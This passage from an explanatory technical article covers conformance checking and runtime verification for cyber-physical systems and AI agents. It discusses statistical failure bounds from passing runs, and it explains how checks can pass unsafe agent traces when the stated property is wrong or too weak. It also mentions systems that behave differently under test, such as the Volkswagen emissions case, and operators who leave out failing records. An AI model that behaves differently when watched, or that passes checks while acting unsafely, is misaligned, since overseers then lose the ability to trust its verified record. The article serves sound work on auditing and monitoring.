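The reachset model reproduced no complete new run because the fitting had matched each time step separately. It can support a limit on the angle, but not a requirement about the order of readings. The simulation model supports all three kinds of requirement, but it allows more behaviour that the real system never shows, which makes safety harder to prove. For a simulated quadrotor, the simulation model's reachable sets were 1.67 times as large per dimension as those of the reachset model.

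Reachset conformance, the weakest relation, lets engineers test components separately and then combine the models. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that the relation is preserved when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For five components with three variants each, engineers need 15 analyses instead of 243. The team demonstrated the method on a test bench for car brakes. Since the component models come from measurements, the guarantee for the whole system is statistical too.

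### Inference from many passing runs

Suppose the auditor picks 300 runs at random and all of them pass. If 1% or more of the system's runs failed the check, the probability of 300 passes would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. She can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* passes without a failure give a bound of about 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. A bound of 1% may not be reassuring, since a system that completes a million runs a day could fail 10,000 times a day.

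The calculation assumes that the model was fixed before anyone saw the runs. If engineers widened it until all 300 runs passed, the passes are weaker evidence. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff derive a bound that takes this into account. If the fitting adjusts *d* numbers, the confidence that the failure rate is at most ε is at least

```
1 − Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ      (sum over i = 0, …, d − 1)
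```

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. For *d* = 1 the formula matches the auditor's calculation. The pendulum model has five adjustable numbers, so 300 runs would only bound its failure rate at about 3%. The team calculates that it would need about 1,160 runs to lower the bound to 2% with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

Both calculations require independent runs, drawn from the same conditions in which people will later use the system. This assumption can fail in several ways:

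- **Repeated scenarios.** Test runs may repeat a few scenarios, as those of A2A-ForensicTrace did. If 300 runs consist of twelve scenarios that turn out the same way every time, the auditor has only twelve observations, and the bound rises from 1% to 22%.
- **Selected runs.** An operator who chooses which records to hand over can leave out the failures. Runs that testers chose in order to provoke failures are not a random sample of normal use either.
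- **Changed conditions.** A new version of the language model, a new tool or a new group of users can change the failure rate. An attacker who looks for the rare failing input can make it common.
- **Systems that behave differently under test.** Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention Volkswagen's emissions software, which deliberately ran differently in the laboratory than on the road. No number of laboratory runs would have revealed the cars' emissions in traffic.

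An auditor can reduce the last two problems by drawing her sample from records of actual use. She still cannot extend the result to future conditions that differ from those in the sample.

### Failed checks without harm

The safety proof shows that *M* lies within *P*, the set of safe runs, but some safe runs may lie outside *M*. A failed check therefore means that the three-line argument no longer applies, not that the run was unsafe. In the tank example, the controller exceeded its flow limit but the tank did not overflow. A check may also fail because the model is too narrow, the monitor condition is stricter than the model, a sensor is faulty, or the abstraction function reported a data flow that never happened.

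An investigator can find out whether harm occurred by testing the safety property directly on the record, provided the record is accurate. It also helps to know how far the run departed from the model, which Abbas and colleagues measure as a difference in time and a difference in value. Suppose the proof shows that the model keeps the tank's level below 9.8, and at every moment the real level was within 0.1 of a level that some run of the model had at about the same time. The real level then stayed below 9.9, so a tank with a maximum of 10 did not overflow, even though the exact check failed.

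### Passes for the wrong property

A passing trace does not establish what people need if the proved property is the wrong one. Suppose someone writes *if sent, then queued* instead of *if sent, then approved*, and the model lets the program queue files without approval. The proof is still valid, but a trace in which the program queues and sends an unapproved file passes every check in the bundle.

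A property can also be correct but too weak. *If sent, then approved* does not mention the recipient, so a trace in which the program sends an approved file to a stranger still passes. Adding a variable for the recipient would fix this, but someone has to notice that it is missing. Requirements on what a text says are also hard to state as rules about actions, and most of R-Judge's unsafe records broke requirements of this kind.

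In the extreme case, every run of the model satisfies the property, as with the property about an unchanging variable in Moon and Varshney's experiment. A pass then provides no information about safety.

### Are such checks worth having?

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons to compare an implementation with a model rather than just verify that it meets the same specification. A component from another company may not allow formal verification. Parts of the specification may exist only as ordinary prose or as a set of tests. And the behaviour of a complex system is largely unspecified, so an implementation can meet every written requirement and still do something undesirable. If it behaves like a model that engineers already trust, it probably shares the model's unwritten good qualities.

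The third reason is much weaker for the formal models used with AI agents. Abbas and colleagues have in mind models that predict a definite output for each input. A policy model lets the agent take any permitted action, so we learn little from conformance about behaviour the policy does not mention. Mitsch and Platzer argue that a safety proof needs a check on the real run, and their argument applies to both kinds of model. The faults that Cirstea and colleagues found in distributed programs are practical evidence that such checks are needed.

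The warnings about false confidence come largely from people who build or study such checks. Koomullil reports unsafe actions that met every stated condition, and Rhodes and Kang warn of contracts that authorise harm. Models that engineers rely on can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues compared the full and simplified versions of a widely used model of a Toyota powertrain, and found that the time the engine took to reach its working range was distributed differently in each. They suggest that the simplified version may miss important aspects of the system. A proof about that version might not hold for the full one.

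These researchers do not propose abandoning the checks, and the two positions are compatible. The risk is that a reader will see "verified" and not ask which property the proof covers. Testers can make that risk visible by inserting known unsafe actions into ordinary records, as Koomullil did, and publishing how many pass. The result measures the strength of the property only against violations the testers thought of.
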